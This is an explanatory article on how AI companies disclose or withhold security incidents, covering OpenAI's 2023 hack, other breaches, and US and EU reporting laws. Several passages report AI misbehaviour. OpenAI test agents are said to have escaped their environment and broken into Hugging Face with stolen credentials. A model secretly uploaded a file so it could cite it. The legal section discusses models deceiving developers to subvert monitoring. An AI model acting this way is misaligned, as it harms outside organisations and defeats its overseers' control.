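# Undisclosed security breaches and withheld incidents at AI companies

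## What disclosure means and who can be told

In computer security, disclosure means telling someone that security has failed. At a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), the failure may be a stranger reading internal files, a database open to the whole internet or, since 2026, one of the company's own models breaking into another organisation's computers. The law partly determines who must be told and how soon, and the company decides the rest.

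Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a New York Times report, which The Star republished abroad as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese start-up DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. They warned DeepSeek, which closed off access, and then published their findings. In both cases, the public first heard about the security failure from someone other than the company where it happened.

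### Terms

An intrusion is unauthorised access to a company's systems, such as when a stranger logs in to the staff chat with a stolen password. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, classifies even an attempt to gain such access as an attack, so someone who tries a hundred passwords and gives up has attacked the company without intruding.

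An exposure is data or credentials (passwords, or the keys with which one program logs in to another) left open to anyone who looks, whether or not anyone has taken them. For example, ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations as plain, unencrypted text until an engineer pointed this out in July 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*).

"Incident" is the broadest term, covering any event in which security or control failed. A work laptop left in a taxi is an incident before anyone knows whether its data was accessed, and it remains one if the company finds no sign of theft. NIST, the US standards institute, has a similar definition in *Computer Security Incident*, which includes "actual or potential jeopardy" to information as well as breaches of security policy.

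An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools, often over many steps. For example, an agent can book a train trip by looking up the timetable, filling in the form and buying the ticket, whereas a chatbot would only suggest a train. Developers train and evaluate agents in a test environment, a computer system that they intend to keep isolated from the outside world.

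A misalignment incident is an event in which a model acts against its developer's instructions or intentions. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI defines the term broadly, as any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a very minor case that the company published. A model had correctly listed some large lakes, but the task called for a source, so it uploaded a file of its own to the internet so that it could cite it, without telling the user.

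Two of these terms can apply to the same event. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. This was an intrusion for Hugging Face and a misalignment incident for OpenAI. The organisation that most needed to know was outside the company where control had failed, which complicates the decision about whom to tell.

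### The possible recipients

News of an incident can spread from a company's staff to its board, the affected organisation, customers, a regulator or the police, and finally the public. Staff can search their own systems for further damage, and the board can overrule the executives. An affected organisation can lock the intruder out and customers can change their passwords, if they hear in time. Police can pursue a culprit, and a regulator can compare incidents across companies. Telling any one of these groups is notification. Public disclosure is a statement or report that anyone can read, so it also reaches people nobody thought to notify, including researchers who may recognise the same fault elsewhere.

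A company can tell one group about an incident without the others finding out. In 2023, news of a breach at OpenAI went no further than its board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other episodes, and by the state's account the company was more open with the authorities than with the public. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, on the state's count in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations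 that its agents had got into their systems, and Inc. Russia reports that most of these episodes had not previously become public.

No court has tested any of this, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. But if the counts are right, the state knew of more than fifty incidents that the public did not know about.

Customers may also have customers of their own. Someone who types a question into a note-taking program may never have heard of the firm that runs the AI model behind it. If that firm is breached, the warning has to reach the user through the program's maker.

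### Which date counts

An incident has four important dates: when it happened, when the company detected it, when those affected were notified, and when it was made public. The disclosure lag is normally counted from when the company learns of an incident to when it is publicly disclosed. Critics of a company tend to have a reason to count from the event, while its press office has a reason to count from a later date, and both counts can be accurate. The following example describes one spring at an invented company.

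| Date | What happens | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An intruder copies a customer's files | 121 |
| 20 March | A monitoring program raises an alert, which nobody opens | 102 |
| 10 April | An engineer reads the logs and understands what happened | 81 |
| 1 May | The company notifies the customer | 60 |
| 30 June | The company publishes a report | 0 |

The company can truthfully say that it told the customer within three weeks of finding out. The customer can point out that a stranger had already had its files for two months by then. A newspaper might report a four-month silence, while the disclosure lag, as usually measured, is 81 days.

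An alert that nobody opened makes the date of detection debatable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out of the test environment. OpenAI claims that it became aware only when Hugging Face told it. People within an organisation also learn of an event at different times. An engineer may understand it weeks before an executive hears of it, so a date of detection means little unless the company also states who detected what.

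The lake file shows how far apart the dates of an event, its discovery and its publication can be. OpenAI discovered the upload on 25 May 2026 and publicly disclosed it 114 days later, on 16 September. A matching description in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* suggests that the upload happened in October 2025. If so, about eleven months passed between the upload and its disclosure, and OpenAI did not know about it for most of that time.

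### Four conditions behind a silence

Outsiders cannot tell a company that has not noticed an incident from one that is concealing it. Chris Parker, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, compares this situation with product recalls, in which a manufacturer may find a defect that neither customers nor regulators can observe. Buie-Moltz reports the comparison in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* and adds that organisations cannot disclose what they never detect.

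A company may not have disclosed an incident because it did not know about it. Internal records can support this explanation if the earliest message about the incident came after an outsider's warning and no one had read and set aside an earlier alert. Not knowing excuses the company's silence, but not its failure to detect the incident. KPBS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important, and California treats the late discovery as evidence of poor monitoring.

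A company may instead know about an incident and still be investigating it. Investigations leave traces, such as preserved logs, contracts with outside specialists and drafts in which the findings change. They also tend to produce findings or statements in stages. OpenAI made its first statement about Hugging Face on 21 July 2026 and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarised the report. If months pass with no new finding and no statement, the claim to be investigating becomes less credible.

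A company may also know enough to disclose an incident and decide not to. Signs of such a decision would be a meeting, a reason and no further work towards publication. In 2023, OpenAI's executives decided not to disclose a hack because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. In 2026, Reuters reported that officials had known of the activity of OpenAI's agents on a German wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Anyone can check reasons of this kind by comparing the earlier reports with the later event.

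Some decisions to withhold findings are only decisions to delay them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI conceded it often held back misalignment findings until it could collate several into one report. This is milder than deciding never to disclose, because OpenAI meant to publish, but it still counts as a decision to withhold because OpenAI delayed the findings for convenience.

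Hiding an incident means acting to conceal it as well as staying silent. The company might make a false statement, delete a record, pressure an employee who wants to speak, or give a regulator an answer that omits what the regulator asked about. California accuses OpenAI of something close to this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes a charge of stonewalling the state's investigation, and the state also alleges that the company discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI answers that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state's headline count of more than 80 came from OpenAI, so the company did disclose something, though the state complains that it got little else. Comparing the state's written questions with OpenAI's dated replies would do much to settle the matter, as would any instructions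 that managers gave to staff.

A single incident can pass through several of these conditions. The invented company did not know in early March, had reason to know from 20 March, and was investigating by mid-April. Its silence in May and June could fall under any of the remaining three, and only its internal papers would show which. Such evidence normally reaches outsiders through a leak, a lawsuit or the company's own decision to publish a dated account.

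### Good reasons to wait

A company that intends to publish details of a breach may have good reason to delay. If the intruder used a flaw in software that many other organisations run, a detailed account published before a patch exists would show other attackers how to break in. To show that this reason applied, the company can point to a dated report to the software's maker, the date of the patch, and its own publication soon afterwards. The reason justifies withholding a description of the flaw until users have the patch, but it rarely justifies withholding the fact that a customer's files were taken.

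Police may ask a company not to disclose a breach so that a suspect does not learn of the investigation. A written request from a named agency, with an end date or review date, would be good evidence that a company stayed silent for this reason. OpenAI could not have given this reason in 2023 because it had not told the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

Unfinished forensics is the hardest reason to assess. Forensics means reconstructing what an intruder did from logs and other traces, and there is nearly always another log to read. But first impressions can be wrong, as events at Fireworks AI in the autumn of 2026 illustrate. Fireworks is a start-up that runs AI models for other companies, including Notion, which makes a note-taking program. Intruders accessed its files on 24 October, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the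 second time in several weeks* (2026).

UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes what followed. On 2 November Fireworks told its partners of the intrusion, which it believed had touched only synthetic test data. On 6 November it warned that real customer records might have leaked, and by 8 November it had a confirmed list. Notion began notifying its own affected customers on 9 November. Fireworks sent customers a notice the same day, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

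A confident public statement on 2 November would have misled people. The early, mistaken notice was still worth sending because the next morning Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted the files it had stored there, five days before anyone had the full list. Unfinished forensics is a reason to postpone the details and mark the first notice as provisional, but a weak reason to send no notice. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, the company may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, while security, legal or responsible-disclosure duties can delay the rest (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

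### Coordinated disclosure

The security profession has a settled practice, called coordinated disclosure, for flaws that outsiders find. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the system's owner, the owner repairs it, and the researcher then publishes. This gives the owner time to make the repair and ensures that the public gets an account from someone with no reason to play the matter down. Wiz followed these steps with DeepSeek. AI companies also report flaws that they find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports such flaws to the vendors and volunteers who maintain the software.

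The practice addresses the flaw but not what others may already have done with it. Wiz's researchers could show that the database was exposed and what kinds of records it held, but they deliberately ran no intrusive queries and could not tell who had accessed it before them. Possible visitors ranged from hobbyists to highly organised groups, according to an assessment in Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity*. If DeepSeek kept access records, those could be checked for earlier visitors, and DeepSeek would be responsible for telling the people whose conversations were in the database.

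## What the law obliges AI companies to report

Most of the reporting duties that bind AI companies come from laws that are not specific to AI, mainly those on identity theft, privacy and investor protection. Each law applies to a particular kind of harm, so a company may have to notify thousands of customers or no one, depending on what an intruder took. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since added duties specific to AI. California's AI duties were in force when AI models broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026, but they did not cover those break-ins.

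### Personal data

Every US state has a breach-notification law. These laws generally apply when someone acquires certain listed kinds of personal information without permission, typically a name with a Social Security number or bank details, or a username with its password. The company must tell the people affected and, in many states, the attorney general. Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days from discovery to tell residents. A company that notifies more than 500 residents must also send a sample notice to the attorney general, who publishes it. Penalties vary by state, and some Californians can sue for a fixed sum if poor security let a thief take their data.

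The state laws' lists of covered data do not include trade secrets, so the laws generally do not apply to an intrusion like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Many chatbot conversations are not covered either. A user's account of a divorce, though intimate, is not covered unless it includes something like an account number.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. It protects any information about an identifiable person, and a breach includes accidental disclosure. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A supplier that handles data for another company, as Fireworks did for Notion, must tell that company without undue delay. Under Article 34, the responsible organisation must also tell the people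 affected when the risk to them is high.

Neither article normally requires a public statement, although a company may make one instead of contacting everyone individually if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must also keep a record of every personal-data breach, including those they decide not to report, so a regulator can check the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

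### Investors and critical infrastructure

Companies listed in the United States must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The filing is public at once, although the US attorney general can authorise a delay for national security or public safety. The penalty is not fixed, but the SEC can take a company to court.

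The rule took effect in December 2023, months after the intrusion at OpenAI, which would have been exempt anyway because it is privately held. The rule also concerns incidents that endanger the listed company's own systems and information. Item 1.05 is therefore a poor fit when a company's agent attacks someone else's server, even if the company has a great deal to tell investors about the attack.

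The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would also apply to private companies. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. Companies don't have to report under the act until a final rule takes effect. The draft covers larger companies in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so it would probably include the big AI developers. Their reports would be confidential, and CISA could subpoena a company that failed to report.

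### The European duty for AI models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

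A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, with updates to follow. Reports go to regulators, not the public. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission could impose them only from August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

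The code's five-day category includes cyberattacks and does not require an injury, so it comes close to describing a model that breaks into another company. But the event must still meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and a company could argue that the duty does not apply to a prototype it has never offered in Europe.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

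None of these reporting duties produces a public account of an incident. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests and provides for an anonymised annual summary to the legislature and the governor, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law also does not require developers to notify an organisation harmed by a model. The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for them.

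The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, one of which covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would have nothing to report under this part until the theft led to death or injury. That could take years, and the link to the theft might be impossible to prove.

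Another branch, "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury," has the same condition. The law does not define loss of control, but the definition hardly matters if no one is injured or killed. Late amendments to the bill added the injury condition to both branches, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law's whistleblower provisions have a separate, slightly wider definition that also counts weight theft that damages property. But that definition only helps to determine which employees the provisions protect and does not widen the company's duty to report.

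The law also covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A developer therefore has to report an autonomous cyberattack only if it causes harm on this scale.

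The remaining branch covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It applies even if no harm results, but excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". For example, a developer might have to report a model that falsified the record of its own actions during ordinary coding work, but not if the developer's researchers had built the task to test for this.

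This exception does not cover all testing. The law could still apply if a model deceived its developer during a test designed to elicit hacking.

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Congress is considering whether to override SB 315 and other state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

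### Why the law missed the 2026 break-ins

In September 2026, Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The attack caused no known injury, and nothing suggests damage near a billion dollars, so it could have qualified only under the provision on models that deceive their developer. OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls and used stolen credentials, but using someone else's password deceives the system that accepts it, which is not the same as deceiving the developer. The state would also have needed evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk.

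The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). No rule required OpenAI to make its public statement about Hugging Face.

In February 2026, before the break-ins, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that it would make a good national standard, though it was too soon to judge how well it worked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By September, Pho reports, he was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and later signing a narrower law.

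SB 1047 would have required an AI company to file a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. A company could still have disputed whether a particular break-in increased that risk.

### Three incidents compared

The table applies these laws to three invented incidents at a company that trains frontier models and has users in California and the EU. The firm whose server the model enters also has customers in both places.

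| Duty | An intruder copies research discussions | An open database holds users' chats | A model under test enters another firm's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | None, unless the files contain listed personal data | Notice to users if someone acquired listed data, such as passwords | The other firm must notify people if the model acquired their listed data |
| GDPR | Applies only to personal data in the messages, such as remarks about named staff | Notice to the regulator within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely, and to users if risk is high | The other firm has these duties if the model reached personal data |
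| SEC Item 1.05 | Public filing if the company is listed and the theft is material | Public filing if the company is listed and the exposure is material | Public filing by the other firm if it is listed and the intrusion is material |
| EU AI Act | None | None, because no model caused the exposure | Arguably a report to the AI Office, within five days under the code |
| SB 53 | None | None | None without injury, catastrophic harm or qualifying deception of the developer |

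A private company might not have to tell anyone about the stolen research, even though that research may be its most valuable property. The open database creates the clearest duties to report, mostly because of the GDPR. Under the US state laws, the duty depends on whether someone acquired the data, and a company without good access records may be unable to tell.

When the model enters another firm's server, most of the duties fall on the firm that suffered the intrusion. The AI company may be the only one that knows about it, but none of the US laws in the table clearly obliges it to warn the other firm.

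### Proposed repairs

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would include the attack on Hugging Face but not the upload of the lake file.

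The request was mainly for a duty to look for incidents. SB 53 gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and a company that monitors its agents properly has less excuse for discovering one late. But monitoring alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, because the injury condition would still apply. California would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

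On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts who would recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The experts' recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. These remain recommendations, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December.

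A week earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, had published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long report on how to put SB 53 into practice. The report describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government checks their claims. It recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it counts how to sort incoming reports among the early choices that will shape the system for years. The recommendation has no legal force, but by publication one contributor had joined the state office that receives the reports, and others had joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

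The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It had not left committee by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill keeps SB 53's four triggers for reporting, but under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), weight theft and loss of control count whether or not anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four triggers therefore require no harm. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified as a loss of control, though the bill leaves that term undefined too.

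Developers would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe it had occurred. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that failed to report an incident for 30 days could therefore face a $30 million penalty, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty for one unreported incident at $1 million. Reports would still be confidential, although state attorneys general could choose to receive them.

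Suppose the spring intrusion at the invented company in the previous section had been a reportable incident. Because its engineer discovered the intrusion on 10 April, the company would have had until 25 April to report it under SB 53 and until 13 April under the federal bill. The unopened alert of 20 March would probably not have started either deadline, because nobody had learned of the intrusion from it.

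In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If the federal definition later proved too narrow, those states could no longer widen their own.

Another federal bill, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department and would cover a model's attempts to evade oversight as well as break-ins, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

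### Objections to broader duties

Tougher rules might protect the companies that ask for them from competition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the technology executive Darren Kimura's argument that OpenAI can absorb the cost of monitoring every training run, but smaller competitors may not be able to. OpenAI itself has said that its new safeguards cause great cost and delay. The burden on smaller competitors is a serious objection to compulsory monitoring, but a weaker one to compulsory reporting, because reporting a known incident to a state office costs little. SB 53 also applies only to developers that can afford an extremely large training run.

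*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary from September 2026, makes the related complaint that the proposed laws add audits and paperwork but do not address the engineering of test environments, where the failure began. A reporting duty would not have contained OpenAI's agents, but it could have given the state an early account of how they got out, which other developers might also have needed for their own test environments.

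Companies that operate nationally also object to having different definitions and deadlines in each state. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent this. A company that has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York can work to the shorter deadline, but conflicting definitions are harder to reconcile. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own.

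Shorter deadlines can lead to mistaken reports. A company may know little after 48 hours, and Fireworks was still wrong about its intrusion when it first told its partners. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports, so they can easily correct an early mistake as long as the state does not treat it as a false statement.

Broader definitions would also produce many more reports. If California is right that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, a duty to report every loss of control could have required more than 80 reports from one company, each due within days. Officials might miss a serious case among dozens of minor ones. The injury condition in SB 53 avoids that problem by excluding almost all incidents. The EU's code instead sets shorter deadlines for more urgent harms. A state could go further by accepting minor incidents in a periodic summary while requiring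 prompt notice whenever a model enters someone else's system.

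## OpenAI in 2023: an intrusion kept quiet and a customer leak announced

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI publicly disclosed one security failure but told only its staff and board about another. In the first, a software fault showed some customers' payment details to other users, and the company published a technical account four days later. In the second, a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum. The public announcement and the disclosure to staff came within six weeks of each other, so a change of leadership or policy is unlikely to explain the difference.

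### What the intruder reached

Almost everything the public knows about the intrusion comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. The newspaper published their account on 4 July 2024. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, is a fuller reprint than the one in The Star. The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI and, according to a caption in The Star, did not get the code behind them.

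The design details the hacker took could be anything from passing remarks to working instructions, and the Times does not specify which. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) adds that no training data, algorithms or results appear to have leaked. This probably means only that the hacker took no files of that kind, since researchers can hardly discuss a design without mentioning its results.

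OpenAI did not dispute the outline. In Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), a spokesperson said that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had informed its board and employees in 2023. The spokesperson did not describe the issue. Other companies would have wanted a warning if the flaw was in messaging software they also used, but few outsiders had anything to learn if OpenAI had merely set up an account carelessly.

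OpenAI told its employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, about fifteen months before the public learned of it. Information shared with a whole workforce is hard to keep secret, which suggests that the executives were content not to publicize the intrusion but were not determined to hide it.

### The two reasons

According to the Times's sources, the executives kept the theft quiet because it had not affected customers or partners and because the hacker seemed to be a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. For the second reason, they did not consider the theft a threat to national security, and Fox Business gives this as the reason OpenAI did not tell federal law enforcement.

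The claim about customers and partners is plausible, since a company doesn't keep its customer records in a forum about technology. But the hacker had entered the messaging systems, and the forum is just the part the sources identify as the source of the stolen details. Staff messages can mention a customer's complaint or a partner's plans. OpenAI would have needed logs of which conversations the hacker opened to be sure that nothing like this had leaked, and the Times report does not mention any.

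Even if the claim is correct, it only shows that customers and partners were not at risk. It implies that the rest of the stolen material was OpenAI's property and that its loss concerned only the company. Some employees disagreed because they feared that China or another adversary could steal technology that might eventually endanger US national security.

Others in the industry were less worried. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest designs would probably not do great harm to society, though it might help a bad actor "down the road". Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines, and Meta was giving its designs away. These companies stood to benefit from reassuring findings, but the Times also found little evidence that AI at the time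 was a significant national security risk.

That assessment applied to the technology of 2024. Knowledge of how to build one model helps with building the next, so a theft in 2023 might cause harm years later. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who also runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told ITPro that state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies, mainly for intellectual property such as research and know-how. Security companies benefit from such warnings, but foreign governments evidently wanted AI research enough for OpenAI's executives to ask whether one was behind the theft.

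OpenAI relied on its belief about who the hacker was as a reason not to involve the police, who were best placed to check that belief. After an intrusion, a company can usually see the network addresses the intruder used, the hours of activity and some of the tools. This evidence can mislead, because intruders can rent an address in another country and copy someone else's tools. The police can get a court order to make an internet provider name the person behind an account, which a company cannot do by itself.

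OpenAI may have had better evidence than this. For example, a hacker who wrote to the company to boast or ask for a reward might have been easy to identify. The Times report does not explain the basis for OpenAI's belief. But private individuals can sell what they steal, and some work for governments under contract, so correctly identifying the hacker in April 2023 would not have shown who had the material by the summer.

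An investigation may reveal little about an intruder. Fireworks AI, a start-up whose customers include Notion, hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks and notified law enforcement after its two intrusions in the autumn of 2026. By 9 November it had evidence linking the first to a criminal group, but it gave no information about who was responsible for the second, according to Claims Journal.

OpenAI's two reasons are also in tension. If the stolen details could not harm anyone else, it would not matter who had them. By relying on the hacker's identity, the executives implied that the same details might have been dangerous in a foreign government's hands. That is a good argument for telling the FBI, which could have investigated without announcing the theft. OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the FBI, and an investigation would have taken up staff time and might have leaked. Even so, OpenAI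 had a weaker case for keeping the theft from the FBI than for keeping it from the public.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a technical program manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024.

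Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists, according to Morris. Both sides give leaking as the stated ground but disagree about the motive. The dates of the memo, the alleged leak and any earlier warnings would help settle that disagreement, but the Times does not give them.

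OpenAI also disputed Aschenbrenner's description of the incident. Bourgeois said the company had dealt with it and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. Morris writes that the breach led him to send the memo, while the Times reports only that he sent it afterwards. These accounts are compatible if he joined later, heard about the intrusion from colleagues and took it as a sign of wider weakness. The board would then already have known about the intrusion, and his memo would have challenged its view of how serious the problem was.

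OpenAI's reply is more persuasive about the incident than about his wider argument. A company that fixes the flaw a lone hacker used may still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Bourgeois said that OpenAI disagreed with his view of its security, but she gave no details in her published statement.

Aschenbrenner also helped make the intrusion public by alluding to it on a podcast shortly before the Times published the details. The public might still not know about it if he and the two anonymous sources had kept quiet.

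### The leak that users could see

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI wrote in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* that its investigation found the same fault may also have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour period that morning.

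The exposed details could include a subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and card type, expiry date and last four digits. Full card numbers did not leak. A stranger could have seen the details on an account page or in a confirmation email sent to the wrong person. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was "extremely low", but it gave no figure. It said that similar errors might have happened before 20 March, although it had not confirmed any.

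The fault was in redis-py, free software that ChatGPT used to fetch user information from a cache. Many requests shared the same connections, and each connection returned its answers in order. If a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in the connection and could go to the next request. Usually that answer was the wrong type of data for the next request, which failed with an error. Occasionally the type matched, and one user saw another's information. The flaw became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

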